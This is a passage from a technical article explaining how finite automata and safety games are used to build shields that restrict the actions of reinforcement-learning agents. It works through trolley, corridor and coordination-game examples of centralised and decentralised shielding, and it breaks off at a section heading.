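# Safe multi-agent reinforcement learning with automaton-based constraints

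## How an automaton turns a safety rule into limits on action

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn it more numerical reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, such as robots in a warehouse or cars on a motorway, learn at once in a shared environment. Reward alone does not stop them from colliding or breaking some other rule along the way. One family of methods therefore expresses the safety rule as a finite automaton, a simple machine with a fixed list of states, and uses it to determine which actions the agents may take at each moment. The rule applies to what the agents do together, but each agent controls only its own actions, and much of the research on these methods deals with that mismatch.

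### Several learners in one environment

The usual model for multi-agent reinforcement learning is the Markov game. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) defines it with n agents, a finite set S of states, a set Aⁱ of actions and a reward function Rⁱ for each agent i, a transition function P, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At every time step, each agent sees the current state s and picks an action, and together these actions form the joint action a = (a¹, …, aⁿ). P(s, a) gives the probability of each possible next state s′, and agent i receives the reward Rⁱ(s, a, s′). Each agent tries to learn a policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to its own actions in each state, that maximises its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the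 number of agents, so with five actions each, two agents have 25 joint actions and six have 15,625. The model assumes that every agent sees the whole state, but real robots seldom do.

Safety during training is a separate problem because agents have to explore. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues describe two agents in a small grid who earn 10 for reaching a goal cell and lose 1 for a collision. The penalty cannot prevent collisions while the agents learn, because they learn about it by colliding. Raising the penalty does not solve this problem and can also limit the reward an agent achieves. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues trained a single robot in a grid world with large penalties for unsafe moves, and it never reached the same reward as the other versions.

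An agent can reach a good final score and still be unsafe. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on slippery tiles beside lava. Without protection, it settled on a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. A common alternative is to cap the expected total of a separate safety cost, but Goodall and Belardinelli (2026), in *RECREG*, point out that such a cap enforces safety only on average, which is a poor fit where even one accident is unacceptable. Training several agents together adds another problem, because each agent's environment includes the others. As their policies change, what an agent has learned about the danger of a move can become outdated even if the physical environment stays the same.

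### From a rule to an automaton

A safety rule applies to a sequence of events, so the first task is to record that sequence. At every step, a labelling function outputs a label containing the few facts that matter to the rule, such as whether an alarm is sounding or how far apart two robots are. The sequence of labels is called a trace. Goodall and Belardinelli give the standard definition: a set of permitted infinite traces is a safety property if every trace outside the set has a bad prefix, a finite beginning that breaks the rule no matter how the trace continues.

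"No two robots ever collide" and "every request gets an answer within five time units" are both safety properties, because a run that violates either one does so at a definite moment. "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is a liveness property. No finite record can prove that it was violated, because the drone might still arrive later. Liveness properties therefore need other techniques.

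Engineers often write safety rules in linear temporal logic, which adds words about time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Its safety fragment contains the rules whose violation always shows up in finite time. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026) build the whole fragment from basic facts and their negations, "and", "or", and two temporal operators. "Next φ" means that φ holds one step later. "φ weak-until ψ" means that φ holds until ψ happens, or forever if ψ never happens. "Always φ" is shorthand for "φ weak-until something impossible". Only basic facts can be negated, because otherwise one could write "not always not arrived", which means "eventually arrived", and a violation of that rule never shows up in finite time.

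A deterministic finite automaton can detect the bad prefixes. It has a finite set Q of states, a start state, an alphabet Σ of letters it can read, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and letter. A safety automaton also has one or more bad states. It enters a bad state exactly when the trace so far becomes a bad prefix, and no transition leads from a bad state back to a safe one. Goodall and Belardinelli mark the bad states as "accepting", while Alshiekh and colleagues mark the safe ones. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) moves from the first convention to the second. It builds the automaton that accepts exactly the bad prefixes, then deletes the accepting states and the transitions into them. A controller has to stay within the part that remains.

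The rule "after the alarm, no robot enters the room until the reset" can be written in the safety fragment of temporal logic as "always, if the alarm sounds, then from the next step on, no entry weak-until reset". "Weak-until" means that the ban stays in force if the reset never comes. Three states are enough for the rule's automaton if at most one signal arrives per step.

| Current state | What happens in the step | Next state |
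|---|---|---|
| Clear | the alarm sounds | Armed |
| Clear | anything else, including an entry | Clear |
| Armed | a reset arrives | Clear |
| Armed | a robot enters and no reset arrives | Bad |
| Armed | anything else | Armed |
| Bad | anything | Bad |

Checking the rule requires memory. Whether a robot may cross the threshold depends on whether an alarm sounded earlier, which the robots' current positions don't show. The automaton's state records only the history needed to apply the rule.

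*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the method, makes the same distinction with traffic lights at a crossing between a highway and a farm road. The rules "never green for both" and "red for both when an emergency vehicle approaches" each concern a single moment, so a truth table can enforce them. The rule "never switch the green light from one road to the other without a phase of red for both" depends on what the lights showed before, so it needs an automaton with three ordinary states (highway green, farm road green, both red) and an error state.

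Automata this small are typical of the examples in the literature because those examples use simple rules. A rule that only forbids certain labels needs two states, one ordinary and one bad. In the worst case, however, an automaton that recognises every bad prefix has a size doubly exponential in the length of the formula, according to *On the construction of fine automata for safety properties*.

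### The game against the environment

The automaton detects a violation as it happens, which is too late to prevent it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff. The driver has to brake long before the edge, before anything abnormal has occurred, and has to know something about how the car moves to judge when.

An abstraction is a simplified model of the environment that keeps only what matters for the safety rule. For example, a model of drones avoiding buildings can omit the temperature and the delivery address. Alshiekh and colleagues formalize the abstraction with a function f that maps each full state to a label, and a second automaton that reads pairs of label and action. The abstraction must be conservative: it must admit every sequence of labels and actions that the real environment can produce, and it may admit more. It needs no probabilities, and it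 can be finite even where the real state space is infinite. A model that is too coarse restricts the agents more than necessary, because the computed limits guard against events that cannot happen, but safety is no longer guaranteed if the model omits something that can happen.

Running the safety automaton and the abstraction in parallel gives a game in which each state pairs one state from each machine. In the multi-agent version by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues, the environment plays against the whole team of agents. The environment picks a label, the team responds with a joint action, and the two transition functions determine the next game state. The team wins if the play never reaches a bad state. Treating the environment as an opponent covers every case that the abstraction allows, however unlikely.

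The states from which the team can stay safe for ever, whatever the environment does, form the winning region. One finds it by elimination. Write δ(g, l, a) for the game state that follows g after label l and joint action a. Then:

W₀ = all game states that are not bad

Wₖ₊₁ = the states g in Wₖ such that, for every label l possible in g, there is a joint action a with δ(g, l, a) in Wₖ

The iteration stops when a round removes no states, and the remaining states form the winning region W. It must stop because there are finitely many states and every earlier round removes at least one. If a state is removed in round k, the environment can force a violation from it within k steps. From any state in W, the team always has a response that keeps the system in W.

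For example, suppose two robots share a heavy trolley on a straight track that leads to the doorway of the room with the alarm. The trolley is 1, 2, 3 or 4 cells from the doorway and moves at 0, 1 or 2 cells per step. At each step the environment sends a signal (alarm, reset or nothing), and then each robot pushes or brakes. The trolley first rolls forward at its current speed, and it enters the room if that speed is at least its distance from the doorway. Its speed then rises by 1 if both robots pushed, falls by 1 if both braked, and otherwise stays the same, but never leaves the range 0 to 2. Once the trolley has entered without breaking the safety rule, it is out of the game and counts as safe.

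The track has 24 states, because each of the twelve combinations of distance and speed can occur with the automaton in Clear or in Armed. Round 1 of the iteration deletes the states in which the automaton is in Armed and the next roll takes the trolley into the room. These are distance 1 at speed 1 or 2, and distance 2 at speed 2. The environment withholds the reset. Round 2 deletes distance 3 at speed 2, because even if both robots brake, the trolley rolls to distance 1 with a speed of at least 1, a state that round 1 deleted. Round 3 deletes nothing.

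| Distance | Speed 0 | Speed 1 | Speed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | stays | Armed deleted in round 1 | Armed deleted in round 1 |
| 2 | stays | stays | Armed deleted in round 1 |
| 3 | stays | stays | Armed and Clear deleted in round 2 |
| 4 | stays | stays | stays |

In the entry for distance 3 at speed 2 with the automaton in Clear, no alarm has sounded, nobody is near the room, and the rule has not been broken. Yet if the alarm sounds now, the trolley will roll through the doorway one step later even if both robots brake as hard as possible. A state like this, where nothing bad has happened yet but no joint action keeps the agents safe for ever, is a dead end. Distance 2 at the same speed is safe in Clear, even though the trolley is closer to the door, because it enters during the current step and the rule forbids entries only from the step after the alarm.

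A bad state is reached by a bad prefix, which no continuation can make satisfy the rule, so the rule alone determines which states are bad. From a dead end, many continuations would still satisfy the rule, such as those in which the alarm stays silent, but the agents cannot guarantee any of them. Identifying dead ends therefore requires the abstraction as well as the safety automaton.

Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2025) treat momentum as continuous in *Uppaal Coshy*, a tool for computing shields. In their example, a player may try to hit a bouncing ball every tenth of a second, and the safety rule is that the ball must never come to rest. A hit succeeds only when the ball is at least four metres up, and each bounce takes away a random part of its speed. Once the ball is too slow to climb back to four metres, it can no longer be saved, though it goes on bouncing for a while. The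 researchers divide the plane of position and velocity into rectangular cells and run the same elimination on the cells, except that the environment moves after the agent. A cell therefore survives if some action can lead only to cells that also survive. Either order of moves can express the other if the game state includes the latest label. To find out which cells lead where, the tool simulates the motion from sample points in each cell. Sampling can miss a transition, so the result is approximate, and they check it statistically afterwards.

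Elimination requires a backward pass through the game graph, which takes time linear in the size of the graph, according to the survey *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* by Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025). The obstacle is the size of the graph, which grows with the product of the two automata. The number of joint actions at each state also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

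### Masking and correcting

A shield is a component that restricts or replaces the agents' actions so that the safety automaton never reaches a bad state. Once the winning region W is known, the shield only needs to look up which joint actions are safe. In game state g with label l, the safe joint-action set consists of all joint actions a for which δ(g, l, a) lies in W. The construction of W ensures that this set is never empty, as long as play starts inside W and the environment behaves consistently with the abstraction.

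In the trolley example, suppose the distance is 4, the speed is 1 and there is no alarm. If both robots push, the trolley reaches the dead end at distance 3 and speed 2, so the shield blocks that pair of actions and allows the other three. At distance 4 and speed 2, all four pairs are safe if there is no alarm, but after an alarm both robots must brake.

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two ways to add a shield to a learning loop, both for a single agent. In masking, which they call preemptive shielding, the shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. In correction, or post-posed shielding, the agent chooses any action, and the shield passes it to the environment if it is safe and replaces it if it is not.

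Masking leaves the final choice with the learner, but the learning algorithm has to be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Könighofer and colleagues note that several popular algorithms have versions that do. Correction works with any learner, even one that has finished training, and the agent needs no information about the shield. However, when the shield replaces the agent's proposed action, it is unclear which action should get the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues discuss either punishing the proposed action or giving it the reward earned by the replacement. With the second option, the agent may never learn to avoid the unsafe action, and the first doesn't guarantee that it will, so the shield has to stay on after training. Könighofer and colleagues recommend tying the reward to the action that was carried out.

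Whether the shield accepts an action depends on the automaton's state, so an agent that observes only the physical state will find the same action accepted on one occasion and refused on another, with no way to tell why. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore let the learner observe the shield's state too. The agent, shield and environment then form an ordinary decision process, and a single-agent algorithm that converges on such processes still converges under the shield. This argument is less useful for several agents because multi-agent learning lacks general convergence guarantees even without a shield.

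They also prove that the shield blocks only the actions it must. For every blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, and in which the action creates a non-zero probability of a later violation whatever the agent does afterwards. This minimal interference is relative to the abstraction, so a better model could allow some of the blocked actions. Their water tank example shows how the calculation accounts for later steps. The tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in up to 2 litres a second, the outflow may be zero, and a valve once opened must stay open for three seconds. The shield, synthesised from a game with 602 states, blocks opening the valve above 93 litres because up to six more litres could flow in before the valve may be closed.

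The experiments in the same paper cover two grid worlds, a simulated car, the water tank and the Atari game *Seaquest*. Each shield with a reported computation time took two seconds or less to compute. In the grid worlds, only the unshielded learners received negative rewards, and the shielded ones tended to learn faster. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of the simulation. In *Seaquest*, the shield prevented every violation without affecting the score.

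The way the shield corrected the agent also affected what it learned. In the larger grid world, where another agent circled the centre, the learner could submit either a single action or a ranking of three, from which the shield took the first safe one. It found the best path only when it submitted a ranking and received no penalty for corrections. Otherwise it learned a worse route. These were small problems with abstractions that the researchers could write down exactly, so the results are stronger evidence that a shield need not harm learning than they are for any claim about large systems.

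In the 2015 paper, Bloem and colleagues designed their shield for hardware. It would sit behind a circuit too complex to verify and change the circuit's output only when a critical property would otherwise fail. It had to act immediately, without halting the circuit, buffering the output, or knowing future inputs. Alshiekh and colleagues kept the safety game and the principle of minimal interference, replaced the circuit with a learning agent, and added the abstraction of the environment. Könighofer and colleagues trace the general idea further back, to supervisory control theory, in which a high-level controller disables certain actions of the controllers below it.

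Worst-case reasoning can be too strict even when the model is right. If an accident is always possible, however improbable, the winning region may be empty, leaving no shield to compute. The usual solution is to put probabilities back into the model and call an action safe if the risk of a violation within a fixed number of steps, assuming the most cautious behaviour afterwards, stays below a threshold. In one demonstration by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone delivers packages in wind that has a 5 per cent chance of displacing it. With thresholds of 3 and 5 per cent over 20 steps, the drone learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a shield that tolerated no risk, which sent it on a long detour around the building. However, the threshold applies to each action separately, so an agent may repeatedly take permitted risks, and the total risk over a whole run can exceed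 the limit the designer intended.

As of 2026, Pranger and Könighofer's *tempestpy* can compute shields from within the widely used Gymnasium interface but cannot yet translate standard multi-agent environments automatically. *MASA-Safe-RL*, a library by Goodall, Adalat and colleagues (2025), accepts automaton-based constraints for one or more agents. Its developers describe it as being at a very early stage.

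All of these constructions produce a list of safe actions, which is enough for a single agent because it can pick any action on the list. For the two robots at the trolley, the list contains pairs of actions, and each robot chooses only one action in the pair, so their separate choices may form a pair that isn't on the list.

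## When a joint action is safe but no individual action is

The difficulty at the trolley arises even in a single step with two agents that each choose 0 or 1. Let C be the set of joint actions that are safe at that step. The agents choose at the same time and cannot communicate, so which actions are safe for each agent depends on what it can assume about the other.

An agent that assumes nothing needs an individually safe action, which is safe whatever the other agents do at the same step. For agent i, these actions form the set

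Safeⁱ(C) = all actions aⁱ in Aⁱ such that (aⁱ, b) lies in C for every combination b of the other agents' actions

Agents that have agreed on limits beforehand can use a rectangle instead. A rectangle gives each agent a non-empty list Rⁱ of its own actions and allows every combination:

R = R¹ × R² × … × Rⁿ

If R lies inside C, each agent can pick any action from its own list and the joint action will be safe. Adalat and colleagues build their shields from such rectangles. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, call a shield Cartesian if its safe joint-action sets have this form.

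A rectangle inside C that cannot be enlarged without leaving C contains every individually safe action, so it is never more restrictive than requiring individual safety. If an action is individually safe for agent i, adding it to agent i's list in any rectangle inside C gives a rectangle that is still inside C. A rectangle that cannot be enlarged must therefore include that action.

### Game 1: the agents must not both choose 1

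Here C = {(0,0), (0,1), (1,0)}. One example is the trolley at distance 4 and speed 1 with no alarm, where 1 means pushing and 0 means braking. An agent can safely choose 1 only if the other chooses 0, so 0 is each agent's only individually safe action. If both agents stick to individually safe actions, the only joint action left is (0,0).

Adalat and colleagues open their paper with this game and suppose that the team earns most from (1,0). Individual safety excludes that pair, but the rectangle {0,1} × {0} keeps it by restricting agent 2 to action 0 and letting agent 1 choose either action. Similarly, {0} × {0,1} keeps (0,1). No rectangle inside C keeps both pairs, because each agent would then be allowed both actions, and together they could choose (1,1).

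Requiring both agents to choose individually safe actions is more restrictive than necessary here, because one agent choosing 0 is enough. In larger teams too, if any agent has an individually safe action, restricting only that agent to it produces a rectangle of safe joint actions in which the others can choose any action.

The agents must use the same rectangle. If agent 1 uses {0,1} × {0} and agent 2 uses {0} × {0,1}, each may choose 1, which can produce the unsafe pair (1,1). *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) prevents this with a fixed, deterministic function that maps any safe set to a largest rectangle inside it. In Game 1, the two largest rectangles have two elements each, so size can't be used to choose between them, but reward might be. If (1,0) earns 10 and the other safe pairs earn 1, the agents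 can earn 10 with {0,1} × {0} but only 1 with {0} × {0,1}. Adalat and colleagues warn more generally that a shield can allow many low-value actions while excluding the coordinated ones that earn the most.

A more generous test lets an agent take any action that occurs in at least one safe pair. In Game 1, this test permits everything, including (1,1). Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling (2024), in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, construct this case to show why one cannot simply project a joint rule onto each agent. In their example, each agent's action sets one of two state variables, and each agent's shield reads only that variable. Each value of each variable occurs in some safe state, so neither shield blocks anything. Their correction keeps a value only if every state containing it is safe, which brings back the strict test and leaves only 0. They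 conclude that the agents often need coordination, meaning an offline agreement about "who does what", with no communication at run time.

### Game 2: the agents must choose different actions

Now C = {(0,1), (1,0)}. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a concrete example in which two robots start midway between two charging bays that can each serve only one robot. Neither agent has an individually safe action, because whatever it chooses, the other may choose the same. The only rectangles inside C are {0} × {1} and {1} × {0}, with one element each, because if either agent had two actions on its list, one of them would match an action on the other agent's list.

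Both rectangles treat the agents differently, so using either one requires a way to tell the agents apart. Two identical robots in symmetric positions that run the same deterministic program will drive to the same bay. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) studies this problem using the XOR game, in which two players each receive a reward of 1 if their actions differ and 0 otherwise. If each player independently chooses action 1 with probability p, their actions differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

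Agents that randomize independently cannot do better than rectangles, even if they use different probabilities. Every combination of actions they choose with positive probability will sometimes occur, so the outcome is certain to be safe only if all those combinations, which together form a rectangle, lie in C. Randomness is more useful when the agents can communicate. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* describes a scheme in which each agent generates a string of random bits, and the agents exchange the strings in a single round and use their order to assign actions. For two agents with k bits each, the strings coincide with probability 2⁻ᵏ. The agents can also choose one after another, but then the number of rounds grows with the size of the team.

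The same symmetry also affects more capable agents. *Theory of Scene* (2026) reports experiments in which identical language-model agents, acting only on a shared observation, chose the same target or the same kitchen station. Having each agent predict the other did not reliably help, because each was as uncertain about the other's choice between equally good options as about its own.

Agents trained together can learn a convention that other agents don't share. In an example from *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), a pair that always shakes hands scores 1, as does a pair that always bumps fists, but a mixed pair scores −1. Similarly, in Game 2, one pair of agents may settle on (0,1) and another on (1,0). If agent 1 from the first pair then works with agent 2 from the second, both choose 0. The designer therefore has to assign the roles, because a safety guarantee cannot depend on conventions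 that agents learn separately.

### The parity rule

Melcer and colleagues use an example with more agents to show why a central shield may require communication. Each of n agents chooses 0 or 1, and a joint action is safe if the number of 1s is even. Half of all joint actions are safe, 2ⁿ⁻¹ in total, but every rectangle inside the safe set has exactly one element.

If some agent i had both 0 and 1 on its list, it could switch from 0 to 1 whatever permitted actions the other agents take. With those actions fixed, the switch changes the number of 1s by one, so the number is odd either before or after it, and the joint action with an odd number of 1s is unsafe. Each agent's list can therefore contain only one action. For two agents, the parity rule requires equal actions, and swapping the names of one agent's actions turns this game into Game 2.

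The number of safe joint actions is therefore a poor measure of how much freedom the agents can have when they choose separately. With six agents there are 64 joint actions, and three simple rules give very different results.

| Rule for six agents | Safe joint actions | Joint actions in the largest rectangle | Combinations of individually safe actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not all six may choose 1 | 63 | 32 | 1 |
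| An even number must choose 1 | 32 | 1 | 0 |
| All six must choose 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first rule is Game 1 with more agents. Every rectangle inside its safe set must restrict at least one agent to action 0, which leaves the other five at most 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The last rule resembles the trolley at distance 4 and speed 2 after an alarm, when both robots must brake. Neither robot can ensure safety alone, but they don't need to negotiate because C has only one element.

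Parity is an extreme case. Melcer and colleagues note that in collision avoidance, the safe set is usually a rectangle, except where agents compete for the same space and one needs the right of way.

### Why some agreement always works

Every non-empty safe set C contains at least one rectangle, as in all of these examples. If a = (a¹, …, aⁿ) is any joint action in C and each agent's list contains only its own part of a, the resulting rectangle {a¹} × … × {aⁿ} contains only a, so it lies inside C.

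The argument extends to whole runs. For every game state g in the winning region and every label l that can occur there, the designer writes one safe joint action into a table and gives every agent a copy. At each step, the agents look up the entry for the current state and label and carry out their own parts. The resulting game state is also in the winning region, so the table has an entry for the next step. Because everyone follows the table, each agent knows what the others did and can work out the next game state itself. With longer lists, an agent may lose track of the game state, so an algorithm that builds larger rectangles has to prevent that.

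Conversely, every joint action that a decentralised shield permits must be safe, so if no central shield exists, no decentralised one exists either. Agents that know the state and have agreed on their roles can therefore stay safe in exactly the same states as a team under central control. In game theory, *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* (2014) similarly argues that coordination against nature is trivial when everyone has perfect information, because one can compute a winning strategy for the team as a single player and give each member its part.

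Melcer and colleagues call the one-entry table a trivial solution because it leaves the agents no freedom to explore. But the table need not reduce reward. Adalat and colleagues point out that a finite, fully observable cooperative game always has a deterministic optimal policy, meaning one that prescribes a single joint action per state. Some table therefore contains the best safe behaviour, but the designer usually doesn't know which one before the agents have learned. Larger rectangles let the agents explore to find that behaviour.

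The trolley example shows how much agreement between the robots matters over a whole run. Under joint control, 19 of the 24 states are in the winning region. The elimination can be repeated with a stricter test, in which a state survives a round only if, after every possible signal, each robot has an action that leads to a surviving state whatever the other robot does. A robot cannot count on slowing the trolley by braking, because the speed falls only if both robots brake.

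Round 1 deletes the same three states. Round 2 deletes distance 2 at speed 1 and distances 3 and 4 at speed 2, each with the automaton in Clear and in Armed. Rounds 3 and 4 delete distance 3 at speed 1 and distance 4 at speed 1. Eleven states remain. In eight of them the trolley stands still, and in the other three it is about to enter the room with the automaton in Clear. From a standstill at distance 2, 3 or 4, neither robot may push, so the trolley never moves. If the robots instead agree on one safe pair of actions for each situation, all 19 states remain.

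Whether a task has a decentralised shield depends on what the agents may assume about each other. Adalat and colleagues report that three of their six benchmark tasks admit no "factorised" shield, meaning one that allows each agent only actions that are safe whatever its teammates do. In a simulated warehouse, an unloaded robot must not stay in the cell directly ahead of a robot carrying a requested shelf. Clearing the cell can require both robots to make compatible moves in the same step, so the blocking robot may have no individually safe action.

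In a routing task, a teammate must stay off one agent's reved path. In a single-step version, where the teammate's action is 1 if it enters the path and 0 otherwise, the safe set is {0,1} × {0}, with the path owner's action listed first. This set is a rectangle, but the owner still has no individually safe action, because nothing it does can keep the teammate away. Adalat and colleagues find decentralised shields for both tasks once the agents can rely on contracts, which are promises about one another's behaviour.

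### Game 3: one agent cannot see which pair is safe

Game 3 adds a hidden bit x, which only agent 1 observes. If x = 0, only (0,1) is safe, and if x = 1, only (1,0) is safe. For example, the two charging bays could have different plugs, and only robot 1 could read the signs showing which plug is where.

Each value of x leaves a non-empty safe set, so each has a one-element rectangle. But agent 2 would need to choose action 1 when x = 0 and action 0 when x = 1, and it cannot tell which case it is in. Its strategy must be uniform, which *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* (2022) defines as choosing the same action in states that the agent cannot tell apart. Whatever agent 1 does, the pair is unsafe when x = 1 if agent 2 always chooses 1, and unsafe when x = 0 if it always chooses 0. If agent 2 chooses 1 with probability q, the pair is safe with probability at most q when x = 0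 and at most 1 − q when x = 1, so in at least one of these states the probability of safety is at most one half.

Agreeing on a plan in advance doesn't help because x has no value yet, and agent 2 cannot adapt its part afterwards. A one-bit message from agent 1 would solve the problem, and so would a central shield that sees x and instructs both agents. An earlier observation could also be enough if it revealed x and agent 2 remembered it.

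Whether the agents can stay safe in Game 3 depends on the meaning of "can". *Bisimulations for Verifying Strategic Abilities* distinguishes objective ability, where a strategy only has to succeed from the actual state, from subjective ability, where it must succeed from every state the team considers possible. The agents have objective ability for either value of x. For example, "agent 1 chooses 0 and agent 2 chooses 1" works if x is 0. But they lack subjective ability, which a safety guarantee requires.

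Agents can sometimes agree on a safe plan even when one of them cannot see the full state. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) describes a game in which two agents must choose the same action in one state and opposite actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If they agree that agent 1 always chooses 0, the plan fails because agent 2 doesn't know whether to choose 0 or 1. If they agree that agent 2 always chooses 0, the plan works because agent 1 can choose 0 in the first state and 1 in the second.

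Each of the two states has two one-element rectangles, so there are four combinations, two of which give agent 2 the same action in both states. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. Game 3 has only one combination, and it fails.

An agent may also know the right action but have no good reason to rely on its partner. *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps* describes a situation in which both players should choose "out". Player 1 does not know this. Player 2 knows it, but does not know whether player 1 will also choose "out".

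### Four kinds of failure

Yang and Yoshida call it a shield failure when a shield has no action it can guarantee is safe. An agent that receives an empty list of safe actions cannot tell from the list alone what caused the failure, and the remedy depends on the cause.

| Failure | Condition | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No individually safe action | C is not empty, but an agent has no action that is safe against every choice by the others | Game 2 | Roles fixed in advance |
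| Best joint action excluded | The chosen rectangle lies inside C but omits the joint action with the highest reward | Game 1 with {0} × {0,1}, if (1,0) earns most | A different rectangle, or communication |
| States an agent cannot tell apart | Each state has a safe joint action, but no choice of rectangles gives the agent an action that fits all of them | Game 3 | Better observation, memory or a message |
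| Dead end | No joint action keeps the agents safe for ever | The trolley at distance 3 and speed 2 when the alarm sounds | None at that point; the agents must avoid the state earlier |

In the second failure, the agents stay safe and each always has at least one allowed action, but they earn less reward. This loss is visible only when their reward is compared with what they would earn under a better rectangle or a central shield.

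To find the cause of an empty list, one can suppose that every agent sees the full state and has the same table of joint actions. If the table has no entry for that state, the state is a dead end. If it has one, the agents lack either an agreement or information. In Game 2, giving the agents the table is enough. In Game 3, agent 2 would have the table but still not know which line to read. The "blind" agents that Yang and Yoshida study, whose observations never change, face this problem at every step.

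An algorithm can also report failure because it picked the wrong rectangles. The simplest method in Melcer and colleagues' 2024 paper picks one rectangle for each state, then lets each agent keep only the actions that are on its list in every state it might be in. In their game of same and opposite actions, this method reports failure if it starts from the plan in which agent 1 always chooses 0, even though a safe plan exists.

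## Central and regional shields for collision avoidance

A single component can solve the coordination problem if it receives every agent's chosen action before any agent moves and can change any of those actions. In Game 1, it can allow (1,0) and (0,1) while blocking (1,1). ElSayed-Aly and colleagues used this design to build the first shields for multi-agent reinforcement learning, which they tested on collision avoidance. They also developed a regional version because the central shield became too large to compute for more than two agents.

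### Two agents in a corridor

Their running example is a corridor of six cells, numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, with a blue agent in cell 3 and an orange agent in cell 4. At each step, both agents move left, move right or stay. The label is the signed distance d, which is blue's cell number minus orange's, so d = −1 at the start. With blue's action written first, the safety rule says that none of the following may ever happen:

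- d = 0
- d = −1 together with (stay, left), (right, left) or (right, stay)
- d = 1 together with (stay, right), (left, right) or (left, stay)

The first line covers two agents in the same cell. The other two cover neighbouring agents that run into each other or swap places. The rule must include the swap explicitly because (right, left) takes the agents from d = −1 straight to d = 1, so d = 0 never appears in a label. From d = −2, the same joint action puts both agents in the cell between them. The rule doesn't list this case, but the shield derives it from the abstraction, where the action leads from d = −2 to d = 0.

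The rule does not depend on earlier events, so its automaton has one ordinary state and one bad state. The second automaton, the abstraction, records how each joint action changes the distance and omits the goals and rewards. In the product of the two automata, (stay, left) leads from the starting position to a bad state. The shield therefore replaces it with (stay, stay). Orange receives a penalty of −1 because the shield changed its action, and blue receives no penalty.

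At d = −1, the rule allows six of the nine joint actions. If blue goes left, orange may do anything. If blue stays, orange may stay or go right, and if blue goes right, orange must go right too. These six pairs do not form a rectangle, but a central shield can allow all of them. At d = −2, only (right, left) is unsafe, which is Game 1 again, so either agent may approach as long as the other does not.

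### Which agent gives way

The principle of minimal interference requires a shield to correct only what would otherwise lead to a violation. With several agents, this does not determine which safe joint action to substitute. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues also require the replacement to change as few agents' actions as possible. After (stay, left) at d = −1, the replacement (stay, stay) qualifies because it changes only orange's action. But (left, left) also qualifies because it changes only blue's action, even though it would move blue out of the way and penalize blue for orange's move.

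If the agents choose the head-on actions (right, left) at d = −1, stopping both changes two actions, while replacing only blue's action gives (left, left), which the rule allows. The shield must therefore turn one agent round and let the other advance. Only the agent it turns round receives the penalty, although both agents' actions would have contributed to the collision. If the shield always resolves such ties against the same agent, that agent could learn to avoid encounters and the other to ignore them.

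There is good evidence for overriding few agents. Zhang, Bastani and Kumar (2019), in *MAMPS*, studied the question for robots that have finished training. With N robots there are 2ᴺ ways to choose which ones to override, so their algorithm searches step by step. It first simulates every robot following its learned policy. It switches any robot that would be in danger to braking, then simulates again, because a braking robot can get in the way of another. In one of their examples, the middle robot of three brakes for an obstacle, the robot on the right must then brake as well, and the one on the left keeps following its learned policy. Robots under this shield often reached their goals about ten times as frequently as under a shield that stopped every robot whenever any was in danger, and neither shield allowed a collision.

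### What the guarantee depends on

The safety proof for the central shield assumes that every agent observes the joint state and that the shield receives all the chosen actions, checks them and returns its corrections before any agent moves. Melcer and colleagues (2022) call such instantaneous communication unrealistic in many environments. If orange's choice reaches the shield after orange has moved, the shield can no longer correct it.

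The proof also assumes that the abstraction is sound, but it doesn't have to be detailed. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues suggest that low-resolution satellite images could be enough to build a shield for search-and-rescue robots, which would learn the details of the terrain themselves. Alshiekh and colleagues consider the need for this kind of model the main drawback of shielding in general.

Even in the corridor, it is easy to get the abstraction wrong by ignoring the end walls. Suppose blue is in cell 1 and orange is in cell 2, and an agent that walks into the end wall stays where it is. If both choose left, blue stays in cell 1 and orange also moves into cell 1. The rule allows (left, left) at d = −1, and an abstraction that only subtracts one movement from the other would wrongly keep the distance the same. A sound abstraction must include the possibility that (left, left) leads to d = 0,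 and likewise (right, right) at the other end. Since the distance alone doesn't determine whether an agent is next to a wall, the shield must block both joint actions at d = −1 everywhere, including the middle of the corridor. This leaves four joint actions, in which blue goes left or stays and orange stays or goes right. In the head-on case, the shield now has to change both agents' actions, because no safe pair contains either original action.

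Melcer and colleagues, who also used relative positions as labels, went through several abstractions with "subtle but serious bugs" before they had accurate ones. A shield cannot detect such an error by itself, because it evaluates safety using the same faulty abstraction.

### Two agents in four mazes

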